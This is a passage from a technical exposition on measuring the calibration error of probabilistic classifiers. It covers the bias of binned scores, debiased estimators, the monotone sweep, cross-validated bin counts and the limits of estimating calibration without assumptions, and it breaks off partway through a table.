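Kumar and colleagues describe the same accumulation for the plug-in estimate, which puts the observed frequencies into the formula without correction. Each bin adds a bias of order 1/n, so B bins add a total of order B/n. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the average squared score with B bins differs from the population value by at most B/n. For a calibrated model whose predictions p are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6, and they find a bias of B/(6n) when no bin is empty.

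The formula also gives the test set size needed to keep noise from exceeding a real error. If predictions are near 0.8 and the L2 error is 0.02, keeping the squared noise no larger than the squared error requires 6,000 cases with 15 bins and 40,000 with 100 bins.

Collecting more data does not help if the analyst adds bins at the same rate. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proves that the score of a perfectly calibrated model then levels off at a positive "noise floor" however large the test set becomes. Chatterjee and Barber used one bin for every 20 cases in some of their simulations. For evenly spread predictions, the squared noise is then 1/120 for any n, equivalent to an L2 error of 0.09. Their scores showed a persistent upward bias.

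### Why the bias is worst for well-calibrated models

Noise matters less when the real gap is large. Suppose that a bin has a true gap g and that the observed frequency has a standard deviation s. If g is several times s, the observed gap nearly always has the same sign as the true one. Chance then lengthens it as often as it shortens it, and the absolute gap is right on average. If g is zero, chance can only lengthen it. The average squared gap is g² + s² for any g, but after the square root the s² matters less as g grows. For s = 0.04, as in a bin of 100 predictions near 0.8, the figures are:

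| True gap | Average absolute gap | Root of the average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| 0.04 | 0.047 | 0.057 |
| 0.08 | 0.081 | 0.089 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.204 |

The noise therefore shrinks the differences between the scores of well-calibrated models. A model with a gap of 0.04 in every bin would have an L1 score only about 1.5 times that of a perfectly calibrated one. Recalibration usually leaves models in this range, and researchers often compare recalibration methods by the third decimal place of their scores.

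### Simulations with a known true error

The true calibration error of a real network is unknown, so nobody can directly measure a score's bias on it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, by Roelofs, Cain, Shlens and Mozer, instead measures bias on simulated models that resemble real ones. The researchers choose a distribution of confidences and a calibration curve, which together fix the true error. They then draw many artificial test sets from these and calculate the score on each. The bias is the average score minus the true error.

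To make the artificial models realistic, they started from the published outputs of ten image classifiers, spanning four types of network and three data sets (CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes). They used only the top label. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, to each network's confidences. For the calibration curve, they fitted several simple regression models that always increase with confidence and kept the one that best balanced fit against complexity.

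The fitted distributions are very lopsided. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the mean confidence is 0.98, and about 93% of predictions fall into the top one of 15 equal-width bins. The ImageNet networks are less extreme, with mean confidences of about 0.85. As a check, Roelofs and colleagues compared the ECE of the real outputs with the average ECE of the simulated ones. The two differ by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points, which they call close. The simulated scores were all higher than the real ones on CIFAR-10, for example 8.4% against 6.7%, and all lower on CIFAR-100. These differences don't affect the measured bias, since the true error of each simulated model is known, but they show that the simulated models are only rough copies of the networks.

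The main experiments used 15 bins, the L2 error and 1,000 artificial test sets for each sample size. The ordinary binned score could be above or below the true error. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. The bias rose as the true error fell and was highest for perfectly calibrated models. For these, the best number of bins was four or fewer, which makes sense because such a model has no opposite gaps that could cancel within a wide bin.

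Two of their figures agree well with the squared-noise formula. They found that with 5,000 cases, the score of a perfectly calibrated model could be off by 2%, and the formula gives √(15/30,000), or 2.2%, for evenly spread confidences and 15 bins. With 200 cases, they found that a score of 12% could mean a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. The formula gives √(0.05² + 15/1,200), or 12.2%, for evenly spread confidences and a true error of 5%. A perfectly calibrated model would score about 11%, so a score of 12% on 200 cases is almost no evidence of miscalibration.

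The bias can also lead to the wrong choice of recalibration method. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues compared histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling, and checked whether the method with the lowest standard ECE also had the lowest estimated true error. It did for three of the ten networks, about as often as a method chosen at random would. The test is small, and the estimates of true error depend on fitted curves, but it gives little support for choosing a method by ECE.

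### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Equal-count bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for all the binned scores Roelofs and colleagues tested. The advantage was large on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and smaller on ImageNet. They attribute it to confident networks leaving only a few cases in each of the lower equal-width bins, which makes the observed frequency there unreliable.

The formula for squared noise shows how much a few cases can matter. Suppose that a perfectly calibrated model gives 960 of 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.99 and ten answers each a confidence of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. Ten equal-width bins leave five occupied, and ten equal-count bins hold 100 answers each:

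| Bins | Noise in the squared score | Its square root | Noise in the L1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-width | 0.00080 | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| Equal-count | 0.00017 | 0.013 | 0.009 |

With equal-width bins, 99% of the squared noise comes from the 40 uncertain answers, because each of the four sparse bins adds its full p(1 − p)/n. Equal-count bins group those 40 answers with 60 confident ones, so their noise counts only once, in a larger bin.

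In the last column, by contrast, equal-count bins are slightly noisier, because an L1 score gives a sparse bin much less influence than an L2 score does and twice as many equal-count bins contain data. Roelofs and colleagues measured only the L2 error and list the L1 error among the extensions still to study. Their results are good evidence for equal-count bins in L2 scores of confident classifiers, but not necessarily for ECE and ACE as most papers calculate them. Equal-count bins can also hide errors where predictions are sparse, and noise calculations for a calibrated model do not show this.

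### How small an error a test set can detect

A perfectly calibrated model can score above zero on a finite test set, so Roelofs and colleagues also asked how high a score must be to rule out perfect calibration. They simulated models with evenly spread confidences and calibration curves of the form c^d, where c is the confidence and a larger d means more overconfidence. The test allowed a 5% chance of flagging a perfectly calibrated model. Detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 test cases. With fewer than 500, the error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably. These limits applied to the standard ECE and to their own improved score, although the standard ECE missed more errors, particularly with fewer than 10,000 cases.

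With 15 bins and evenly spread confidences, a calibrated model's squared score averages roughly 2.5/n, with a standard deviation of about 1/n across test sets. For 10,000 cases, the average is 0.00025 and the standard deviation is 0.0001. A true error of 2% raises the average by 0.0004, or four standard deviations, but the miscalibrated model's score also varies, so the error would still go undetected on some test sets. For 500 cases, the standard deviation is 0.002. An error of 5% raises the average by 0.0025, little more than one standard deviation, while an error of 10% raises it by 0.01, or five standard deviations.

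Once the bins are fine enough to show the error, adding more makes it harder to detect. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) derives a signal-to-noise ratio for tests of small errors that is proportional to nε²/√(2N), where ε is the binned error and N is the number of bins. Going from 10 bins to 100 cuts this ratio by a factor of about three, unless the finer bins reveal a larger ε.

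The problem is worse for training methods that try to reduce calibration error directly, because they often calculate it on batches of 128 examples. Roelofs and colleagues consider this potentially flawed for batches below about 1,000. By the squared-noise formula, a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidences would have an L2 score of about 0.14 on a batch of 128 with 15 bins.

### Choosing the number of bins

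The best number of bins balances the two errors. If the calibration gap changes by at most L per unit of predicted probability, M equal-width bins hide an L1 error of at most about L/M. The noise grows as √(M/n). The sum is smallest when M is proportional to the cube root of n, and it then shrinks as n^(−1/3). *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* derives this rate. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) also derive it in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, which gives upper bounds on the bias for both equal-width and equal-count bins.

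The cube root of 1,000 is 10 and that of 10,000 is about 22, so the usual 10 or 15 bins are not unreasonable for common test sets. But halving the error takes eight times as much data. The guarantee is also weak. With accurate labels, 10,000 cases, 22 bins and L = 1, the bound in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* is about 0.11 at 95% confidence, and many models have an ECE well below that. The actual error is usually much smaller than such a worst-case bound, but the bound can't show that a score of 0.02 is accurate.

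The ideal multiple of the cube root depends on L, which the analyst doesn't know. Chatterjee and Barber tested several rules on four ready-made models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using an estimate from 50,000 reviews in place of the true error. Ten bins worked well for two of the models but were inconsistent for the other two. The cube-root rule left a noticeable bias for those two, while √n bins approached the reference value as the sample grew. In simulations with a rapidly alternating gap, ten bins failed at every sample size, and the rules that add bins as the sample grows needed much larger samples.

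### A measured error that rises with the number of bins

Kumar and colleagues recalibrated VGG16 on ImageNet by Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the model's confidences. The L2 error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least doubled with more. The L1 error also rose, with either kind of bin. They call the L2 increase statistically significant and conclude that using 15 bins had hidden error, but noise could produce the same result.

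A calibrated model with VGG16's accuracy of 64.3% has an average p(1 − p) of 0.23 minus the variance of its confidences p. If the confidences have a standard deviation of 0.26, that average is about 0.16. With 100 bins and the 25,000 test images, noise alone would then give an L1 score of about 0.02 and an L2 score of about 0.025.

The amount of this noise in the published figure depends on the estimator, which is specified in the code but not in the paper's account of the experiment. The code, *Uncertainty Calibration Library* (Kumar, 2019), calculates the plug-in estimate, then recalculates it on 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are test sets of the same size drawn at random with replacement from the original. The plotted value is twice the plug-in estimate minus the median of the bootstrap estimates.

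This adjustment removes only part of the noise. Resampling adds a second dose of noise to the one already in the data. If the true squared error is T and the squared noise is N, the plug-in estimate is about √(T + N) and the bootstrap median is about √(T + 2N). For a calibrated model, the plotted value is then 2√N − √(2N), which is still 59% of the original noise. The code for ImageNet lists between 2 and 512 bins. The following table shows what the method would give if the true binned error stayed at exactly 0.02, so that finer bins revealed nothing:

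| Bins | Noise alone | Plug-in estimate | Plotted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 128 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| 256 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| 512 | 0.057 | 0.061 | 0.038 |

Leftover noise alone would nearly double the plotted value at 512 bins but raise it by only a quarter at 128, so a doubling at 128 bins would have to be mostly real. Kumar and colleagues do not state in the text how many bins the doubling took. Its statistical significance does not settle whether it is real, since the bootstrap confidence intervals contain the same leftover noise as the plotted values.

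Their conclusion that 15 bins understate the error may well be right, and their constructed example proves that this can happen. But the doubling in their experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Plotting the squared plug-in estimate against the number of bins would be a better check. Noise would raise the estimate in a straight line, by about 0.0000064 per bin here, while a real hidden error would add an increase that levels off as the bins become fine enough to show it.

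Kumar and colleagues had only 8,000 CIFAR-10 images for measurement and a model with 93.1% accuracy. They attribute their inconclusive L1 results to the small data set and the small error. With 128 bins, L2 noise alone could reach 0.03.

### Reading a small score

A perfectly calibrated model does not score zero on a finite test set, so it is useful to compare a model's score with what a calibrated model would get on the same test set. An analyst can simulate this by keeping the model's predicted probabilities, replacing each real outcome with a random one that is 1 with the predicted probability Z, and calculating the score with the same bins. After 1,000 repetitions, the average estimates the score expected from noise alone, and a calibrated model with these predictions would exceed the 95th percentile only about 5% of the time.

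*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), which trains networks to infer the unknown settings of scientific simulators, uses a formula for this baseline, based on binomial noise in each equal-width bin. In the notation used here, with n_b cases near p_b in bin b, it is approximately

expected ECE of a calibrated model ≈ (1/n) × Σ_b √( 2 n_b p_b(1 − p_b) / π )

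The baseline depends on how a model's confidences fall into the bins, so each model needs its own baseline, even on a shared test set. The observed ECE in that paper stayed within the 95% range for a calibrated model at every number of bins tested.

The 100 rain forecasts had an ECE of 0.06 across three bins, with 50 forecasts near 0.10, 20 near 0.50 and 30 near 0.80. With these bins, the formula gives an expected ECE of 0.052 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, with a standard deviation of about 0.023. The observed 0.06 is therefore well within the range of chance, although the gaps of +0.06 and −0.10 looked like real faults.

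A model can score near the baseline and still have a large calibration error. With ten equal-width bins, the 1,000 answers at 0.52 and 0.58 have an ECE of 0.003, below the baseline of about 0.013 for a perfectly calibrated model. With 15 bins, their ECE is 0.465 against a baseline of 0.018. Repeating the comparison with several numbers of bins therefore reveals the error.

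## Correcting binned scores for noise

An analyst can keep the bins and either subtract an estimate of the score's sampling noise or choose the number of bins based on the data, using fewer when the data are noisy. Neither correction detects errors that cancel within a bin.

### The debiased estimate

Take a bin m with nₘ predictions, mean predicted probability pₘ and observed frequency oₘ. On average, the squared gap (oₘ − pₘ)² equals the true squared gap plus the variance of oₘ. That variance depends on the true frequency, which the analyst does not know, but oₘ(1 − oₘ)/(nₘ − 1) has the right average and uses only the data. Subtracting it in every bin gives the debiased estimate:

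debiased squared error = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × [ (oₘ − pₘ)² − oₘ(1 − oₘ) / (nₘ − 1) ]

The formula comes from meteorology. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, and Jochen Bröcker in a paper of the same year proposed it to correct the reliability term of the Brier score, which is too high on finite samples. For a bin of 100 predictions with a mean of 0.80, the correction works as follows:

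| Observed frequency | Squared gap | Estimated noise | Debiased squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.0021 | 0.0079 |
| 0.76 | 0.0016 | 0.0018 | −0.0002 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.0016 | −0.0016 |

In the first row, the estimated gap falls from 0.100 to √0.0079, or about 0.089. A true squared error cannot be negative, but the estimate in the second row is, because the observed gap is smaller than chance alone would produce on average. The gap in a perfectly calibrated bin is less than one standard deviation about 68% of the time, so most estimates for such a bin are slightly negative, a few are clearly positive, and they average to zero.

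The 100 rain forecasts in three bins, with an ECE of 0.06, have a squared score of 0.0048 and an estimated noise of 0.0062. The debiased estimate is therefore −0.0014, which provides no evidence of miscalibration.

Many analysts replace negative estimates with zero because they want to take a square root or because a negative error looks like a mistake. Clipping brings back some of the bias because it removes the low estimates that balanced the high ones. If each bin is clipped separately, about 48% of the noise remains in the squared score of a perfectly calibrated model. Clipping only the total over 15 bins leaves about 15%. Analysts who average results over several data sets or models should therefore average the unclipped squared estimates and take the root at the end.

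The correction is not exact. Ferro and Fricker show that no decomposition of the Brier score can be free of bias, and that theirs only has smaller biases. In a bin with a single prediction, the variance can't be estimated from one outcome, and the formula divides by zero. The correction is also too large when the predictions in a bin differ, because the spread of the outcomes then partly reflects real differences between cases. For a calibrated model with a mean prediction of 0.8, this excess is about 0.5% of the correction if the bin is 0.1 wide. For an equal-count bin stretching from 0.3 to 0.9, it is over 10%.

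### Why fewer cases are enough

Kumar and colleagues show how much the correction saves. They ask how many test cases an analyst needs to estimate the squared error 𝓔² to within half of its true value. Ignoring logarithms, their upper bounds for B bins are of the order of

plug-in estimate: B / 𝓔²

debiased estimate: √B / 𝓔²

They also argue that, in the worst case, the plug-in estimate needs at least on the order of B/𝓔² cases. With 100 bins, the debiased estimate therefore needs about a tenth as many. The theorems contain an unspecified constant, so they give the ratio but not the number of cases.

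The saving arises because errors cancel across bins once their average is zero. In the plug-in score, the noise from each bin is always positive, so the total grows in proportion to B. After the correction, the error in each bin is as likely to lower the total as to raise it on average, and the bins' errors are independent. Their sum then grows only as √B/n, as the distance covered in a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps. For a calibrated model with 10,000 predictions near 0.8, the figures are:

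| Bins | Average noise in the squared plug-in score | Standard deviation, with or without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00024 | 0.00009 |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.00023 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0007 |

An L2 error of 0.02 has a square of 0.0004. With 100 bins, the noise in the plug-in score is four times that square, but the scatter of the debiased estimate is only about half of it. The correction removes the average noise but doesn't change the scatter from one test set to the next.

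The theorem for the debiased estimate requires every bin to hold at least 1/(2B) of the population. Equal-count bins chosen on separate data meet this condition with high probability, but equal-width bins can be almost empty. The debiased estimate's advantage also fades on very large test sets, because once the noise is small compared with the real calibration error, both estimates become more accurate at the same rate, 1/√n.

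Kumar and colleagues tested the two estimates on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They used 3,000 images to recalibrate it and to round its outputs to 10 or 100 values per class. They then drew samples from the remaining 7,000 images 1,000 times and compared each estimate with the error on all 7,000, which is the true error for samples drawn from those images. The debiased estimates were closer to the true error, especially with 100 values or small samples. With 10 values their advantage was less clear, although they avoided very bad estimates.

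The choice of estimate can affect which model a developer uses. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues looked for a classifier with a calibration error below 1.5%, allowing for uncertainty in the estimate. They could safely use 100 output values per class with the debiased estimate but only 15 with the plug-in estimate, and the classifier with 15 values had a 13% higher mean squared error.

### A heuristic for absolute gaps

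ECE and ACE use absolute gaps, for which no simple formula gives the bias. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating it by simulation. For each bin, the analyst draws many artificial frequencies from a normal distribution with mean oₘ and variance oₘ(1 − oₘ)/nₘ, and calculates the score that they would give. The amount by which the average simulated score exceeds the observed one is the estimated bias:

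corrected L1 score = observed score − (average simulated score − observed score)

For the bin with a mean prediction of 0.80 and an observed frequency of 0.76, the simulated gaps average 0.048. This is 0.008 more than the observed gap of 0.040, so the correction lowers the gap to 0.032. If the observed frequency were 0.70, the correction would lower the gap only from 0.100 to 0.0995, because chance rarely changes the sign of such a large gap.

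The method treats the observed frequency as the true one. It therefore leaves about 59% of the noise in a perfectly calibrated bin, as does the bootstrap adjustment in the ImageNet experiment. Kumar and colleagues call it a heuristic and prove no guarantee for it, but in their tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 it was much closer to the target than the plug-in score.

### The monotone sweep

The other correction limits the noise by limiting the number of bins. Its best-known version is ECE-sweep, which Roelofs and colleagues proposed in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. The analyst follows these steps:

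1. Sort the predictions by confidence.
2. Divide them into two equal-count bins and calculate the accuracy in each.
3. If accuracy never falls from one bin to the next, add one more bin, divide the predictions again and repeat the check.
4. Stop at the first number of bins for which accuracy falls somewhere, and go back to the previous number.
5. Calculate the ordinary binned score with that number of bins.

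The method also works for the probabilities of one class. The twelve pictures in the ACE example have probabilities for "cat" from 0.01 to 0.95. The two cats in the middle group had 0.40 and 0.50, and three of the four pictures with the highest probabilities were cats. Suppose the fourth had 0.90. With two bins, the frequencies of cats are 0 and 0.83, and with three they are 0, 0.50 and 0.75. With four they are 0, 0, 1 and 0.67. Because the frequency drops from 1 to 0.67, the sweep stops at three bins, and the L1 score is 0.11.

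Accuracy should not fall as confidence rises, so an observed fall is probably noise and a sign that the bins are too small. On a larger test set, chance is less likely to produce a fall at a given number of bins, so the sweep reaches more bins. By a rough calculation, it would stop at about 9 bins for 1,000 evenly spread predictions from a calibrated model and at somewhat under 20 for 10,000. These numbers are close to the cube root of n, the number of predictions, which is the number of bins that balances noise against cancellation for a smooth calibration curve.

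Roelofs and colleagues defend the monotonicity assumption with a result from signal detection theory. With unlimited data, a model that maximizes likelihood, as most classifiers are trained to do, must have a monotone calibration curve. They add that recalibration methods usually make the same assumption. But a real network only approximates the ideal model in this result, and they exclude cases where the test data differ from the training data. They also note that a model trained by another criterion may have a curve that falls.

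Where the assumption fails, the sweep can miss almost all of the error. Rossellini and colleagues' forecaster predicts 0.74 whenever an event is going to happen and 0.76 whenever it isn't, and the event happens 75% of the time. With two equal-count bins, the event's frequency falls from 1 in the lower bin to 0.5 in the upper one, so the sweep goes back to a single bin. Its score is then 0.005, the absolute mean gap, while the true L1 error is 0.385. For the 1,000 answers at 0.52 and 0.58, however, accuracy rises from 0 to 1 and never falls for any number of bins, so the sweep continues until each answer has its own bin and gives the true error, 0.465.

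In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) used the sweep for all calibration measurements on 30 open-weight language models. Half of these models were further trained to follow instructions, which often involves more than maximizing likelihood, so the theoretical argument for a monotone curve is weaker for them.

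A related method also chooses the bin edges from the data. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm starts with every prediction in its own bin and merges neighboring bins whenever the observed frequency drops from one to the next. *TCE* (2023) uses it to find the non-decreasing step function that best fits the outcomes, but limits the size of the bins because the algorithm can produce bins with far too few or too many cases.

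### Fixed rules and cross-validation

Most studies set the number of bins by a rule that ignores the outcomes. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) uses 15 equal-count bins, or fewer if a bin would otherwise hold under 25 cases. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, uses Sturges' rule, a formula for histograms, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The rules agree fairly well on small test sets but not on large ones:

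| Test cases | Smaller of 15 and n/25 | Sturges: log₂ n + 1, rounded up | Cube root of n | Square root of n | n/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 32 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 15 | 22 | 100 | 500 |
| 50,000 | 15 | 17 | 37 | 224 | 2,500 |

The best number of bins depends on the shape of the calibration curve, so no fixed rule suits every model. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View...*, propose choosing the number by cross-validation. They show that calculating ECE amounts to fitting a simple curve to the test set. Inside each bin, the curve is the predicted probability plus a constant, and the constant that minimizes the squared error is the bin's observed gap. The ECE is the average distance between this curve and the predictions.

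An analyst can then tune the number of bins in the fitted curve by cross-validation. They split the test set into parts, fit the curve to all parts but one, and measure its squared error on the part left out. After repeating this for every part and every candidate number of bins, they keep the number with the lowest error, preferring fewer bins when the errors differ by less than 0.1%. Unlike the sweep, this procedure does not assume that accuracy rises with confidence. It is justified because lowering the expected squared error on new data lowers the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the true one by the same amount.

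To test the methods, Kängsepp and colleagues needed a nearly exact calibration curve. They used CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and estimated the true curve from a million of them. They then recalibrated three networks by six methods and drew test sets of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 images. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true curves:

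| Test set | 15 equal-count bins | Sweep | Cross-validated bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images | 0.0133 | 0.0114 | 0.0115 |
| 3,000 images | 0.0085 | 0.0076 | 0.0082 |
| 10,000 images | 0.0066 | 0.0068 | 0.0059 |

The sweep and cross-validation both estimated the curve better than 15 bins on the smaller test sets, and cross-validation was best on the largest. For estimating the size of the calibration error in top-label confidence, however, 15 fixed bins were among the best methods, while the sweep's score was off by 0.0051 on average and the cross-validated score by 0.0064. A curve can be wrong in detail and still lie at the right average distance from the diagonal, because its errors in different places offset each other. Kängsepp and colleagues applied Kumar and colleagues' debiasing to the binned scores in these experiments, so the good result for 15 bins applies to the debiased score.

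### Debiasing against the sweep

Roelofs and colleagues compared the two corrections on simulated models whose true calibration error they knew. Both corrections used equal-count bins, and the debiased estimate used 15. The absolute bias of the L2 score, averaged over models, data sets and sample sizes, was 0.347 for the sweep and 0.504 for the debiased estimate. The paper gives no unit for these figures but reports its calibration errors in percent, so they are almost certainly percentage points. The difference is then about 0.16 points, which is statistically significant but small. The sweep's advantage was largest on small test sets, and its scores varied less between test sets.

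For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimate instead had significantly less bias than the sweep. The sweep doesn't subtract noise, so its score still contains noise that depends on how many bins it ends with. A perfectly calibrated model needs at most four bins, but the sweep typically uses more. The debiased estimate removes the average noise for any number of bins. But Roelofs and colleagues measured the L2 error after taking the square root, which introduces bias even if the estimate was right on average before. This bias matters most on small test sets, where the estimates vary widely.

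They conclude that the choice between the two corrections depends on how miscalibrated the analyst expects a model to be. They admit that they are "splitting hairs", since both corrections were consistently better than the standard score.

The setup favored the sweep because all the calibration curves that Roelofs and colleagues fitted to real networks came from families that rise steadily with confidence, as the sweep assumes. They simulated no model with a falling curve, so the comparison doesn't show how much the sweep loses when its assumption is wrong.

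The same limitation applies to their test of choosing a recalibration method, which also relied on the fitted curves. Ordinary ECE selected the right method for only three of the ten networks, while the sweep selected it for seven. The sweep was right for all four CIFAR-10 networks and three of the four CIFAR-100 networks, but for neither ImageNet network. It was right on every network where ECE was right, and on four others. If the two scores were equally good, one of them would still come out ahead on all four of those networks about one time in eight. The result is encouraging, but ten networks are too few to settle which score is better, and the test did not include the debiased estimate.

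### Cancellation inside bins

On average, the debiased squared estimate equals the squared binned error, which is at or below the true squared error because errors can cancel inside bins. In the ordinary score, noise raises the estimate and partly offsets this cancellation, but subtracting the noise removes that offset.

In an extreme case, the 1,000 answers at 0.52 and 0.58 all share one of ten equal-width bins. The bin's squared gap is 0.000009 and the estimated noise is 0.00025, so the debiased estimate is about −0.00024. The true squared error is 0.2187, so an analyst who relied on this estimate would find no error in a very badly calibrated model.

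Debiasing makes it easier to look for hidden errors, because an analyst can use many more bins before the scatter becomes a problem. For example, in Kumar and colleagues' experiment on 25,000 ImageNet images, the L2 error seemed to double from 0.02 as they added bins. With 512 bins, the debiased estimate of the squared error would have a standard deviation of about 0.0003. A real doubling would raise the squared error by 0.0012, about four times that standard deviation, so the debiased estimate could have shown whether the increase was real.

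The formula needs at least two predictions per bin to estimate the noise, so 10,000 cases allow at most 5,000 bins. With 5,000 bins and a calibrated model whose predictions are near 0.8, the estimate of the squared error would have a standard deviation of about 0.0023, which is larger than the square of any L2 error below 0.048. Even bins this fine would miss a gap that changes sign between neighboring predictions.

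## What cannot be estimated without assumptions

A better estimator cannot remove the cancellation inside bins. When a model gives nearly every case its own probability, no method can reliably estimate its true calibration error from a finite test set unless the analyst assumes something about the calibration curve. The alternative is to measure a quantity that is easier to estimate than the true error.

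### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a model never gives two cases exactly the same probability and all its predictions are close to 0.5. If each outcome is an independent coin toss whose chance of heads equals the prediction, the model is calibrated and its calibration gap is zero everywhere.

In the fixed world, there is a very large but finite stock of possible cases, say a trillion. Someone has tossed the same weighted coin once for each case in the stock, and that case has had the same outcome ever since. Whenever the model predicts 0.5000317, for example, the event happens, and whenever it predicts 0.5000318, the event does not. The true frequency at each prediction Z is therefore 1 (with probability Z) or 0 (with probability 1 − Z), and the average squared gap is

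Z(1 − Z)² + (1 − Z)Z² = Z(1 − Z)

which is about 0.25 for predictions near 0.5.

An analyst could tell the worlds apart only if the same case appeared twice in the test set, because only the fixed world guarantees that its two outcomes agree. With n test cases drawn from a stock of M, the chance of any repeat is at most n(n − 1)/(2M). For 10,000 test cases and a stock of a trillion, that is 0.005%. However large the test set, a large enough stock would make repeats just as unlikely.

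Any estimator therefore has practically the same average result in both worlds. The right answer is 0 in the calibrated world and 0.25 in the fixed one, so the estimator must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them. Chatterjee and Barber prove the general version. Let Ê be any estimator of the squared L2 error from n cases, and suppose that the model's predictions can take every value in some interval around c. Then

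largest value of |E[Ê] − E[r(Z)²]| over all distributions ≥ c(1 − c)/2

The right side does not depend on n. It is 0.125 for c = 0.5, 0.045 for c = 0.9 and 0.005 for c = 0.99. For comparison, a model with a gap of 0.1 at every prediction has a squared error of 0.01.

Chatterjee and Barber adapted their result from a theorem about confidence bounds in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). Suppose an analyst wants a number that exceeds the true L1 error with 95% probability, whatever the distribution. This number must typically be at least E[|Y − Z|], the average distance between prediction and outcome, because that is the true L1 error in the fixed world. For a perfectly calibrated model with predictions near 0.8, that distance is about 0.32, so the analyst could never certify the model as well calibrated.

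These results concern guarantees that hold for every distribution at a given test set size. For one fixed distribution, an estimate can converge to the true error as the test set grows, and Chatterjee and Barber prove that their rank-based score does. But an analyst with 10,000 cases can't know whether that is enough for the estimate to be close to the true error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting.

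### Assumptions that rule out the fixed world

The problem disappears if the model uses only a few predicted values. A forecaster who gives only multiples of 10% repeats each value many times, so an analyst can estimate the frequency of the event at each one. Rounding a neural network's output has the same effect. The rounded model may be better calibrated than the original, but the result is valid for the rounded probabilities that users then see.

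Rossellini and colleagues show that a guarantee requires something like rounding. If a procedure uses n cases to produce a model and guarantees a small L1 error for every distribution, the model's output must usually be one of at most about n² values, unless the outcomes are nearly certain. This follows from the argument about repeats, since n draws from many more than n² equally likely values would rarely include the same value twice. Platt scaling and temperature scaling produce continuous output, so neither can have such a guarantee, however well it works in practice.

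For continuous output, the analyst can assume that the calibration curve is smooth, so that she can pool neighboring predictions because their frequencies are similar. She can also assume that the curve never falls. Either assumption excludes the fixed world, where the curve jumps between 0 and 1 hundreds of billions of times. Chatterjee and Barber use a weaker condition that covers both cases, a limit on the total variation of the gap, which is the sum of all its rises and falls. If the calibration curve never falls, the gap's total variation is at most 2. They leave open whether total variation determines exactly which errors a finite sample can reveal.

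The fixed world resembles ordinary image classification. A photograph of a cat always shows a cat, and a neural network gives nearly every photograph a different confidence. In any finite collection of photographs, the calibration curve is therefore 0 or 1 at nearly every confidence, and a classifier that is right 80% of the time at confidences near 0.8 has an L1 error of about 0.32 there. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, argue that the L1 error probably greatly overstates how far such networks are from calibration. The smooth curve that most analysts have in mind describes a wider population of all the photographs that might have received a confidence near 0.8, so assuming smoothness is partly a decision about what to measure.

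The data can't confirm the smoothness assumption either. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes how this affects the width of confidence bands. If an analyst knows that a curve has smoothness s, where s = 1 roughly means a bounded slope and s = 2 a bounded second derivative, she can draw a confidence band about n^(−s/(2s+1)) wide. For 10,000 cases and ignoring constants, this is 0.046 for s = 1 and 0.025 for s = 2. If she wants a band that is valid for every curve with a smoothness of at least 0.1, the width is about 0.46, even if the actual curve is very smooth.

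### One formula for most measures

Researchers who want to avoid such assumptions replace the true error with a measure that they can estimate for any distribution. Most of these measures come from one formula:

calibration error = largest value of E[w(Z)(Y − Z)] over all w in a set W

The functions w are called test functions and can be thought of as betting strategies. A gambler sees only the prediction Z and can buy or sell tickets that cost Z and pay 1 if the event happens. She trades at most one ticket each time, buying w(Z) tickets if w(Z) is positive and selling if it is negative. Her average profit is E[w(Z)(Y − Z)]. If the model is perfectly calibrated, no strategy makes a profit on average. The calibration error is the average profit of the best strategy in the set W, so a larger set gives a stricter measure. Berta and colleagues trace the idea to a 2008 paper by Kakade and Foster.

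The table applies five sets of strategies to the 1,000 answers (450 wrong at a confidence of 0.52 and 550 right at 0.58) and to the timid forecaster, who says 30% when the frequency of rain is 10% and 70% when it is 90%:

| Strategies allowed | Measure | 1,000 answers | Timid forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same trade at every prediction | Size of the mean gap | 0.003 | 0 |
| The same trade within each of ten equal-width bins | Binned L1 error (ECE) | 0.003 | 0.2 |
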